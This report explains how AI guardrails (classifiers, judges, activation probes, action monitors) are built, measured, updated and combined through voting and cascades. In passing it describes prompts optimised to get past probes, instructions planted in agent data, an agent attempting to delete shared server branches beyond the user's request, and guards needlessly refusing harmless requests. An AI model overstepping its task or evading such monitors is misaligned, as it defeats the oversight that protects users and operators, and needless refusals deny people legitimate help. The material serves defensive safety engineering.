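# Combining AI Guardrails and Testing Them Separately from the Model

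## What is a guard layer, and what mistakes can it make?

Companies that offer a large language model as a service usually surround it with programs that read what users send, what the model writes back and, if the model can operate software, what it proposes to do. Engineers call these programs guardrails, safeguards, monitors or moderation. In this report, a guard is a component outside the model's own training that reads a request, a response or a proposed action and can allow it, block it, or escalate it to a person or to a check that uses more computing power. The protected model is the model inside the guards. The pipeline is all the guards, the order they run in and the rule that combines their verdicts into one decision.

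A guard can let a harmful item through or block a harmless one. Because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, most of the requests a guard blocks can be harmless even when its error rates are very low.

### From the user's question to the answer

Suppose someone asks a household assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. An input guard checks the question first. A careful parent and a would-be poisoner could word it the same way, but the guard allows it because most people who ask want to stay safe. The protected model then writes an answer, and an output guard checks it before it reaches the user. The output guard would block the answer if it gave instructions for poisoning someone instead of safety advice.

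Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a layout with guards on both the input and the output, and gives a reason for each. Blocking a request at the input avoids running the main model, while the output guard catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. Some products screen only the input or only the output. Screening the output tends to make the user wait longer, because the service may have to hold text back until the guard has checked it.

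An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, also needs a guard that checks its actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's programming agent. Fixed rules allow edits inside the user's own project and tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files. A second language model checks everything else. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools returned. In one logged incident, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code base), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic designed the guard to block such actions, since the user may have meant only the local copies. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row,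 or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

Previously, a person had to approve every action, and this seems to have worked badly. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the guard stopped 89%.

A guard built for conversation is not automatically suited to this job. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the cases in AgentDojo, a test suite in which outsiders plant instructions in the data an agent reads. It wrongly blocked about one in ten harmless items in both sets.

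Developers also train the protected model itself to refuse. A trained refusal and a guard's block may look identical to the user, but the refusal comes from the same weights (the numbers adjusted during training) that produce every other answer, so changing it means changing the model. A guard gives a separate verdict that the operator can log, adjust or overrule. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) add monitors to guard Google's model against requests for help with cyberattacks because they judge current refusal training too easy to get around.

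### Kinds of guard

*Guardrails*, mozilla.ai's catalogue of guards, includes small yes-or-no classifiers, hosted moderation services with word filters, and language models that grade text against a policy the customer writes. Most designs fit one of five descriptions.

| Kind of guard | What it reads | Relative cost | Needs the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | Text, or the name and details of a proposed action, matched against fixed patterns | Close to nothing | No |
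| Small fine-tuned classifier | Request, response or both | One pass through a small model | No |
| Judge | The item plus a written policy | High; can equal the cost of the protected model | No |
| Probe | The protected model's activations | Very low | Yes |
| Exchange classifier | The response together with the request that led to it | Depends on the model it is built on | Only if built as a probe |

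A fine-tuned classifier is a small language model that its developers have trained further on labelled examples. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) presents two from IBM, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, which can be used with any language model because they need only text. A judge is a general model that the operator gives a policy and asks for a verdict, without any special training. This makes the policy easy to rewrite, but Kramár and colleagues point out that a judge as capable as the protected model can double the cost of the service.

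Probes are cheap because most of their work is already done. While a model reads or writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the squeezing function. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. They also average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one stray word does not trigger a flag.

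Probes slow a running service slightly. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured a more elaborate probe with 64 users at once. When the probe shared a processor with the protected model, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%. Each probe is also tied to the activations of one particular version of a model, a drawback that *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines.

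Unlike the others, the exchange classifier reads the response together with the request, because some harmful responses look harmless on their own. A developer can build one from a small classifier or a probe. Anthropic's earlier pipeline used one classifier for inputs and another that saw only outputs. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which required about 50% more computation. Paid testers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt.

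### Two errors and the threshold between them

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a guard lets through. Recall is the share it catches, so the two add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, and specificity is the share it allows. All four describe the guard on one class of items at a time, harmful or harmless. Precision mixes the classes: of everything the guard blocked, it gives the share that really was harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is high only when both are:

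F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Most guards produce a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which the guard acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe at two thresholds on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. At the higher threshold, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. At the lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%, or 111 more harmful requests and 28 more harmless ones.

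Those harmless requests came from a test of needless refusals on security topics, and they are harder to classify than everyday traffic. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the same two settings flagged 0.09% and 0.56%. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of harmless traffic it was measured on.

A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has no threshold to adjust. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guard adapted to local language use, adds one by using the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer as a score. Padhi and colleagues do something similar with the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Rewording the policy prompt also shifts the balance between misses and false alarms, though crudely. Kramár and colleagues tried nine prompts on their judges and found that these mostly traded misses for false alarms, and that none beat the original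 on both.

There are several ways to choose the threshold, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. The first maximises the sum of recall and specificity. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received, which guarantees no misses on those examples but not on new ones. Both are reasonable on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, like the 100 of each in that paper. Live traffic is far from evenly split, so the first method works badly there because it counts one percentage point of misses as equal to one point of false alarms.

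A guard layer can rank items well overall and still miss harmful ones at the threshold it uses. AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent would carry out planted instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold chosen in advance for a 5% false-alarm budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

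### When harm is rare

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The guard blocks 90 of the harmful requests and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 blocks are correct, so a person reviewing them would read about eleven harmless requests for every harmful one.

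The same guard looks superb on a balanced test:

| Measure | Test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items | Traffic with 100 harmful requests in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Nothing about the guard has changed between the columns. Only the base rate has, meaning the share of all items that are harmful. With base rate π, recall r and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

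precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When π is very small, precision reaches 50% only if the false-alarm rate f falls to about r × π. In the example that is 0.009%, about a tenth of the guard's actual false-alarm rate. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise precision from 8.3% to 47%, while halving the misses would raise it only to 8.7%. Even if the stricter threshold needed to cut false alarms doubled the miss rate to 20%, precision would still be 44%.

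How rare harm is depends on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which warns of the base-rate fallacy in tests of language-model safeguards, assumes that about 8% of user queries are malicious, based on public chat logs. At that rate, the guard above would have a precision of almost 99%. But the 8% covers a broad range of bad requests, and the requests that a guard against help with weapons must catch are much rarer. For comparison, OpenAI measured unwanted behaviours of its own models on public conversations and found rates that spanned four orders of magnitude. Its method could detect rates as low as 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

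Operators set very low false-alarm targets because even a small rate produces many mistaken refusals when traffic is heavy and few requests are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. An earlier version of the system had refused 0.38% of live traffic, and they write that this, along with its computing cost, limited where the company could deploy it. Their final design flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, the earlier version would refuse 3,800 and the final design 500. If only 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes.

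Kramár and colleagues account for the same concern when they choose a threshold. They weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss because attacks are so rare. They weight a false alarm on a harmless request that resembles an attack less heavily than a miss because they can accept blocking a few such requests.

A low false-alarm rate matters even more for agents, because a guard may check one task many times. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action for the Claude Code guard, on 10,000 real actions by its employees. On the same assumption, a session with 100 checked actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic can tolerate this because such a block normally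 makes the agent retry once and does not end the session.

Low false-alarm targets lead to more misses. When Kramár and colleagues earlier gave misses one-fifth as much weight, one probe design blocked 0.21% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.71% of short attack requests instead of 8.58%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that consumer chat and creative tools can tolerate a few misses, while child-safety systems and clinical tools should accept more false alarms because a single miss may be unacceptable.

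## Why keep guards separate from the model, and what does separate updating require?

The main argument for keeping guards separate from the model is that they are easier to change. An operator can adjust the balance between misses and false alarms in minutes by moving a guard's threshold. Changing trained refusals takes another round of training, which may also alter answers unrelated to safety. How far this argument holds depends on the guard's design, and being easy to change also makes it easy to weaken a guard by mistake.

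### What separation makes possible

A guard that reads only text can work with any model that produces text. *Guardrails* lists about 40 guards that a developer can call through one programming interface, so replacing one with another needs little new code. A company can also keep its input guard, policy and record of past errors when it moves its assistant to another supplier's model.

The operator can also test the guard without running the model. Artificial Analysis compared guards by sending each the same 7,232 requests, with the assistant's answer left blank. Such a test cannot cover harmful answers, but anyone can repeat it on a new version of a guard and know that the guard caused any difference. Testing trained refusals requires generating and grading answers, and both steps vary from run to run. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that an automated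 grader changed its harmful-or-not label 4.7% of the time when given the same answer twice.

A September 2026 tutorial from Red Hat swaps one guard for another on an ordinary laptop, with no language model or graphics processor. It uses NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework for building guards. The first guard is a list of text patterns meant to catch attempts to override a system's instructions. It handles five easy prompts correctly, misses four subtler attempts and blocks four innocent questions, including one from somebody who cannot turn off a webcam filter. Changing only a few lines of configuration replaces the patterns with a small trained classifier, which gets 12 of the same 13 prompts right. Eight of the prompts were chosen to expose the patterns' weaknesses, so this score does not measure the classifier's general accuracy.

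Red Hat also suggests writing a separate configuration for each department of a business. A hospital's pharmacy and its billing office could then use the same model with different guards, and each could manage its own rules. If a change to the rules goes wrong, that department can restore its previous configuration. Rolling back the model would also undo every other improvement in the newer version.

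### Policies supplied at run time

A separate guard may still need retraining if its definition of harm is fixed in its weights. In the usual method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, people label thousands of examples under a written policy, and developers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Small changes sometimes don't require retraining. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), users of Llama Guard can exempt one of its 14 categories of harm, but restructuring the categories takes retraining.

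OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, receives the policy with each item and reasons through it to reach a verdict. The operator can therefore edit the policy instead of collecting new examples and retraining the guard. OpenAI uses an internal version of this guard, and often launches a product under a strict policy that it relaxes as it learns more about the risks.

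OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include instructions for answering, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break it, and a few borderline examples. For example, a spam policy might forbid a stranger's advertisement for a course but allow a welcome guide sent to a new subscriber. The policy should state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and should avoid words such as "usually". gpt-oss-safeguard can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but policies of 400 to 600 tokens did better in early tests. Putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy somewhat.

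A guard that accepts a custom policy may not be able to follow every policy it is given. Artificial Analysis groups gpt-oss-safeguard with IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma as guards that take the operator's own criteria, whereas OpenAI lists ShieldGemma among models with built-in definitions of harm. Both descriptions are partly right. Users can rewrite the guideline in ShieldGemma's prompt, but Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma names only four target harms and warns that the model is very sensitive to the guideline's wording. IBM trained Granite Guardian on a list of built-in criteria and lets users add others, but warns that these need testing.

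Newer guards are designed for policies that change. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) accepts an optional policy alongside text and images. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards for agents on policies of 1 to 100 rules, including examples where changing the policy changes the correct verdict. Their 4-billion-parameter guard judged 89.3% of cases correctly on their own test, but 71.8% on DynaBench, an earlier test of the same ability.

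Long policies are hard to apply because the guard must first find the relevant clauses, as *LPG* (2026) points out. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this difficulty with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The first policy had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed a similar structure in invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. A model passed a case only if it named every broken rule and no others.

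| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score when models read the whole policy. The test required guards to match the benchmark's labels exactly, so these figures are not miss rates. The average conversation broke five or six rules, and a guard that found all but one would fail the test but still block the conversation. Exact matching also magnifies any mistakes in the labels, which language models set by majority vote and experts checked on a sample. But the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large to dismiss, and it matters to an operator who adds an exception to a policy and expects the guard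 to apply it. Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organised, recovered most of the loss but required many more calls to the guard.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy at run time. *BARRED* (2026) makes the same criticism of such guards in general and adds that they need much larger models. A trained classifier therefore seems better for a serious, stable kind of harm with plenty of examples, while a written policy makes more sense for a new harm or a rule that the operator expects to revise soon.

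### Objections to an outside guard

An outside guard usually has less to work with than the model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that filters have to decide quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason at length. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that filters with no access to the model's internals cannot make a system aligned. Even if such filters cannot guarantee safety, they can still catch a large majority of harmful requests, as many of the guards in the previous section did.

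An operator can narrow the gap by giving the guard more context, such as the whole conversation. Sometimes the operator may prefer to withhold context so that a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot lead the guard to the wrong decision. Anthropic does this in Claude Code by withholding the agent's explanations from the guard.

Another objection is that a separate guard may not be very different from the model. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard from its gpt-oss models, and Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma 2. A guard and a model built from the same network may share gaps in what they learned. Buying a guard from another company does not necessarily avoid this, since NVIDIA built Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety on Google's Gemma 3. Even unrelated models can have similar blind spots. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that judges from different vendors tended to miss the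 same actions.

Guards also add delay and expense, and Artificial Analysis calls a guard "a tax on every request". An input check can often run alongside the main model, though, with little added delay. OpenAI sometimes starts sending the answer before its reasoning guard has finished, which keeps the service fast but risks showing the user some harmful text. In some recent launches, the company used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning. IBM recommends its main Granite Guardian models only where moderate delay and cost are acceptable, and offers a classifier with 38 million parameters for stricter limits.

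For these reasons, it can help to integrate safety more closely with the model, through probes or training. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies and reports that this works significantly better than its earlier safety training. It has also kept its outside guards, which seems sensible because changing a policy learned in training requires changing the model.

### How much a guard depends on the model

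The closer a guard is to the model, the fewer of the advantages of separation it keeps. In an experiment that illustrates this, Alotaibi and Ahmed placed the same seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, the second of which refuses much more readily. Five of the seven can block a request outright. They tested each of these five on 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with one fixed addition designed to defeat safeguards, and individually optimised for that purpose. The table gives the share that each guard blocked, first with Vicuna and then with Llama 2.

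| Guard | Plain | Fixed addition | Individually optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 96% / 96% |
| Likelihood filter (flags improbable text) | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Token-anomaly statistic (flags odd characters or words) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% / 94% | 22% / 93% | 0% / 49% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% / 44% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

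The first three guards screen the prompt without using the model's activations, and their block rates were identical on both models. This is only weak evidence that an operator could carry the two statistical filters over to a new model, because they blocked either everything or nothing. The guard classifier is a better example of a guard that could be carried over.

The middle-layer probe, by contrast, went from blocking 0% of the optimised requests to blocking 49% on Llama 2. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the increase not to a better probe but to the search for evasive wordings, which worked poorly against the more cautious model. In the run they examined closely, the probe blocked the 48 requests for which the search had found no way past it. Only one of the 48 had succeeded against Llama 2 with no safeguard, so the probe had mostly blocked requests that would have failed anyway.

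Alotaibi and Ahmed had to retrain both probes before using them on Llama 2. For each new model, an operator has to run labelled examples through it, record the activations, retrain the probe, choose a threshold and repeat the tests. The threshold needs particular care. The researchers set theirs to block about 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but with Vicuna the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main benchmark and 15% of a second harmless set.

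Text-based guards avoid the retraining but still need some new tests. An output guard has to judge the new model's writing, which may be longer or organised differently. If the new model can use tools that the old one could not, the guard may also have to judge actions it was not tested on.

### Updating a guard step by step

A safe update starts with pinning, which means fixing the exact version of everything that affects the guard's verdicts. For a judge, that includes the model, the policy, the surrounding instructions, the threshold and the number of items in each call. A model's name may not be enough to pin it. When Yang requested a judge under the name "deepseek-chat", the service answered all 1,638 calls with a model called deepseek-v4-flash.

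A more serious case arose in the same study, which tested guards on 1,119 labelled agent actions. For one judge, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. Twelve of these substitutions followed a refusal, and two left some other trace in the transcript. The remaining 36 were visible only because Yang had logged which model answered each call.

The substitutions were also uneven, with the older version judging 79% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud services and infrastructure but 32% of those in the rule layer's own benchmark. The judge missed 8.6% of harmful actions when the requested version answered and, by subtraction, 12.5% when the older one did. Because the two versions judged different mixes of actions, this gap does not prove that either was better. Without the log, an operator would have reported a single miss rate of 10.5% and attributed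 it to the wrong model.

Yang later repeated the collection with a specific version pinned on every call, and each call returned the version requested. Pinning and logging take little effort, and an operator needs both because the log is the only way to check that each call used the pinned version. Running an open-weight guard on one's own machines gives more control because no outside supplier can replace the weights.

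The next step is to run the old and new guards on a frozen regression set, a fixed collection of inputs with known correct verdicts. The set needs both harmful and harmless inputs. Yang's results for the Claude Sonnet judge show how much can change. Here a miss means the judge neither blocked the action nor escalated it to a person.

| Collection | Version | Misses among 560 harmful actions | False alarms among 379 harmless actions |
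|---|---|---|---|
| Archived | Recorded as Sonnet 4.6 | 38 (6.8%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| Pinned | Sonnet 4.6 | 21 (3.8%) | 76 (20.1%) |
| Main | Sonnet 5 | 95 (17.0%) | 4 (1.1%) |

An operator who moved from the archived judge to Sonnet 5 because it was newer would have more than doubled the misses. Unlike the totals, an item-by-item comparison of the verdicts shows that Sonnet 5 caught 15 harmful actions that the archived judge had missed, and missed 72 that the archived judge had caught. For a second judge, from DeepSeek, the false-alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3% between two collections. Its miss rate barely moved (7.7% and 8.1%), so a regression set made only of harmful actions would have shown almost no difference.

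The first two rows of the table are perhaps more worrying because they are supposed to describe the same model. The archived instructions included a list of example threats. Yang's later collections dropped the list and told the judge not to use tools, and the pinned collection also delivered the cases as files. Yang did not vary these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered. Between 10% and 16% of verdicts also changed when three judges reviewed 100 sampled actions one at a time instead of in batches. The safest course is to treat a guard with an edited instruction header as a new guard and test it again.

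A policy edit can also change which verdicts are correct. The inputs in the regression set should stay frozen, but someone has to relabel the items that the edit affects. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) offers a useful way to score them. It shows a guard the same image under two policies that require opposite decisions, and gives credit only if the guard gets both right. A guard that ignores the policy and gives the same answer both times scores zero on these pairs, although it would be right half the time if each decision counted separately.

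After that, the operator resets the threshold, because the same score may mean different things in two versions of a guard. Suppose the old guard flags 100 of 100,000 harmless requests at a threshold of 0.80 and misses 10% of harmful ones. At the same threshold, the new guard misses only 6% but flags 400 harmless requests. Raising the new guard's threshold to 0.90 cuts its false alarms to 100 but raises its misses to 12%, so it performs worse than the old guard when both have the same number of false alarms. The harmless requests in this comparison should come from the operator's own traffic, because the 1% threshold in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study carried over badly to other text.

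The next step is a shadow run, in which the operator runs the new guard on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic has tested a classifier this way. Reviewers can concentrate on the requests where the old and new guards disagree. If each guard flags 1,000 requests and 700 of these are the same, the guards disagree on 600 requests, 300 flagged by each alone. OpenAI suggests a similar trial for a revised policy, to find definitions that are too broad before they affect anyone. A shadow run cannot show what people do after a block, such as rewording a harmless question or giving up, or whether a blocked agent finds a safer way to do its task.

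To learn that, the operator lets the new guard act on a small share of traffic, perhaps 1% at first. The operator should assign each user to a single guard, so that nobody can retry a blocked request and reach the more lenient one. This stage is good for finding false alarms, delays and crashes, but it reveals very little about misses. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, 1% of a million requests will include about one of them. The evidence on misses still has to come from the regression set.

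Throughout the release, the operator keeps the old guard ready to take over, with its policy, instructions and threshold, and decides in advance what would trigger a switch back. Restoring a text-based guard is usually simple. An old probe works only with the old model, so the operator must either roll back both or keep a probe for each model. A judge hosted by another company may be impossible to restore if the company has withdrawn that version or nobody recorded which version it was. One of Yang's judges came from an archive that recorded no exact version, date or instructions, and Yang could not reproduce its verdicts.

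## How are several guards combined into one decision?

An operator with more than one guard needs a rule that turns the guards' verdicts into a single decision. Two guards that each either flag an item or pass it can produce four combinations of verdicts: both flag it, only guard A does, only guard B does, or neither does. The rule determines for which of these combinations the pipeline blocks the item.

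### Voting rules

The table below gives invented figures for two guards.

| Pattern | Share of harmful items | Share of harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 80% | 0.1% |
| Only A flags it | 8% | 0.9% |
| Only B flags it | 7% | 1.9% |
| Neither flags it | 5% | 97.1% |

Guard A alone catches 88% of harmful items with a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, and guard B alone catches 87% with a rate of 2.0%. Under an any-block rule, where one flag is enough to stop an item, the pair catches 95% with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. Under an all-must-agree rule, the pair catches only 80%, but the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%.

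Adding a guard under an any-block rule can never increase misses or reduce false alarms. Under an all-must-agree rule, it can never reduce misses or increase false alarms. Both statements are true however the guards' errors are related. Predicting the size of the change from each guard's own rates takes a further assumption, and the simplest is independence: whether one guard errs on an item has no bearing on whether another does, among harmful items and among harmless ones. If guard i has miss rate mᵢ and false-alarm rate fᵢ, the formulas are:

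Any-block: miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ; false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

All-must-agree: miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₙ); false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

A majority vote blocks an item when more than half of the guards flag it. For three guards with the same rates, a miss requires at least two of them to miss, which gives:

Majority of three: miss rate = 3m² − 2m³; false-alarm rate = 3f² − 2f³

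Here are the results for three guards that each have a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 1% |
| Any-block | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All-must-agree | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

These figures are accurate only if the guards' errors are independent, which is often not true of real guards. If the two guards in the first table missed harmful items independently, about 1.6% of those items (12% × 13%) would get past both, but 5% do.

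Majority voting can reduce both missed violations and false alarms, but only if the guards look for the same thing. If one guard looks for leaked passwords, another for medical advice and a third for threats, a leaked password will get only one vote out of three and won't be blocked. An any-block rule, which blocks text if any guard flags it, suits guards with different jobs.

A pipeline with an any-block rule keeps every false alarm of its worst guard. Red Hat's tutorial provides a small example with 13 prompts. Combining the text patterns with the trained classifier under this rule would catch no attack that the classifier had missed, but it would add the patterns' four mistaken blocks, cutting the number of correct verdicts from 12 to 8. The operator would do better to remove the patterns, or to keep only those that rarely match innocent text.

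### Spending a false-alarm budget

Suppose the operator of guards A and B can accept a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The any-block rule and guard B alone exceed this limit. The all-must-agree rule stays well below it but catches only 80%. The best choice is to use guard A alone, which catches 88% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The likelihood ratio of a pattern of verdicts is the fraction of harmful items that produce the pattern divided by the fraction of harmless items that do. A ratio of 800 means that the pattern is 800 times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. The operator ranks the patterns by this ratio and blocks them from the top down until reaching the allowed false-alarm rate. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate can catch more harmful items.

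The last column below applies the ranking to a million requests of which 100 are harmful.

| Pattern added to the block list | Likelihood ratio | Total caught | Total false alarms | Harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 800 | 80% | 0.1% | 12.5 |
| Only A flags it | 8.9 | 88% | 1.0% | 1,125 |
| Only B flags it | 3.7 | 95% | 2.9% | 2,714 |
| Neither flags it | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | about 194,000 |

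Moving from guard A alone to the any-block rule would block seven more harmful requests and about 19,000 more harmless ones. A company might accept that trade-off when screening for help with mass-casualty weapons, but probably not when screening for rude language. The rarity of harmful requests doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect how many more harmless requests each step blocks for every additional harmful one.

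With a budget of 2%, the operator could randomly block about half of the items that only B flags and catch nearly 92%. Kramár and colleagues advise against random rules in a guard against misuse, because someone whose request is blocked can resend it until it gets through.

Scores allow finer choices than yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the items that only guard B flags include some with very high scores, and these make up 4% of all harmful items but only 0.2% of harmless ones. Their likelihood ratio is 20, higher than that of the items only guard A flags. Suppose also that the higher-scoring items that only A flags make up 6.5% of harmful items and 0.5% of harmless ones, a ratio of 13. Blocking these two groups, along with everything that both guards flag, catches 90.5% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Guard B is now useful, because the combination catches more harmful items than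 guard A alone and has a lower false-alarm rate.

A common way to combine scores is a weighted average:

combined score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

The pipeline blocks an item when the combined score exceeds a threshold. For example, two guards have equal weights, and each would block at 0.80 on its own. One request scores 0.75 on both guards, and another scores 0.82 on one and 0.05 on the other. An any-block rule allows the first request and blocks the second. A weighted average with a threshold of 0.60 blocks the first and allows the second, because their averages are 0.75 and 0.435. This is often the better decision, because two high scores can be stronger evidence than one slightly higher score paired with a low one.

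Neyman and Pearson's result implies that ranking inputs by their likelihood ratio is best. If the guards' errors are independent, the likelihood ratio for a set of scores is the product of the separate ratios, so their logarithms add up. A weighted sum of scores therefore gives the best ranking when each score rises linearly with the logarithm of its own ratio. The operator can fit the weights on labelled examples, which also gives less weight to guards that largely repeat each other.

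Averaging scores goes wrong when a score of 0.7 means something different for each guard. A guard is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the items it rates as 70% likely to be harmful are harmful. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) measured the calibration of two guards on Chinese legal and compliance questions. The typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 13.1 percentage points for a classifier based on word frequencies and 1.1 points for a small neural model, so averaging their raw scores would mix two different scales.

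A weighted average can also hide a high score from a specialized guard. If a guard that detects stolen passwords scores a message 0.99 and four other guards each score it 0.05, the average with equal weights is 0.24. The operator can add a separate rule that blocks a message based on the specialized guard's score alone.

### How a cascade works

A cascade saves money by running a cheap guard on every case and a more expensive one on only some. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Viola and Michael Jones's 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

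In the simplest design, the first guard uses little compute and can allow a request or escalate it to a second guard that uses more, but it can never block a request. Anthropic's recent pipeline starts with a stage of this kind. Suppose the first guard escalates 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second guard blocks 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

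In a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the first guard escalates about 50,000 harmless requests to a second guard that uses more compute. If the first guard blocked them itself, it would wrongly refuse about one harmless request in twenty. The second guard releases all but about 500, for a final false-alarm rate of 0.05%. A false alarm by the first guard adds only a second check and perhaps a short wait, so the operator can set its threshold low and accept many false alarms.

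The second guard never receives the two harmful requests that the first guard allowed, so even a perfect second guard could not bring the miss rate below 2%. In this example the total miss rate is 6.9%, with 2% missed at the first stage and 4.9% at the second. The design is an all-must-agree rule carried out in sequence. It blocks a request only if both guards flag it, so it misses more harmful requests than either guard would alone.

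Many cascades also let the cheap guard block the most obvious cases. This takes two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

- score at or below t₁: allow
- score between t₁ and t₂: escalate
- score at or above t₂: block

The overall rates and cost are then:

miss rate = a + e × m

false-alarm rate = b + g × f

average cost = cost of the cheap guard + share of traffic escalated × cost of the costly guard

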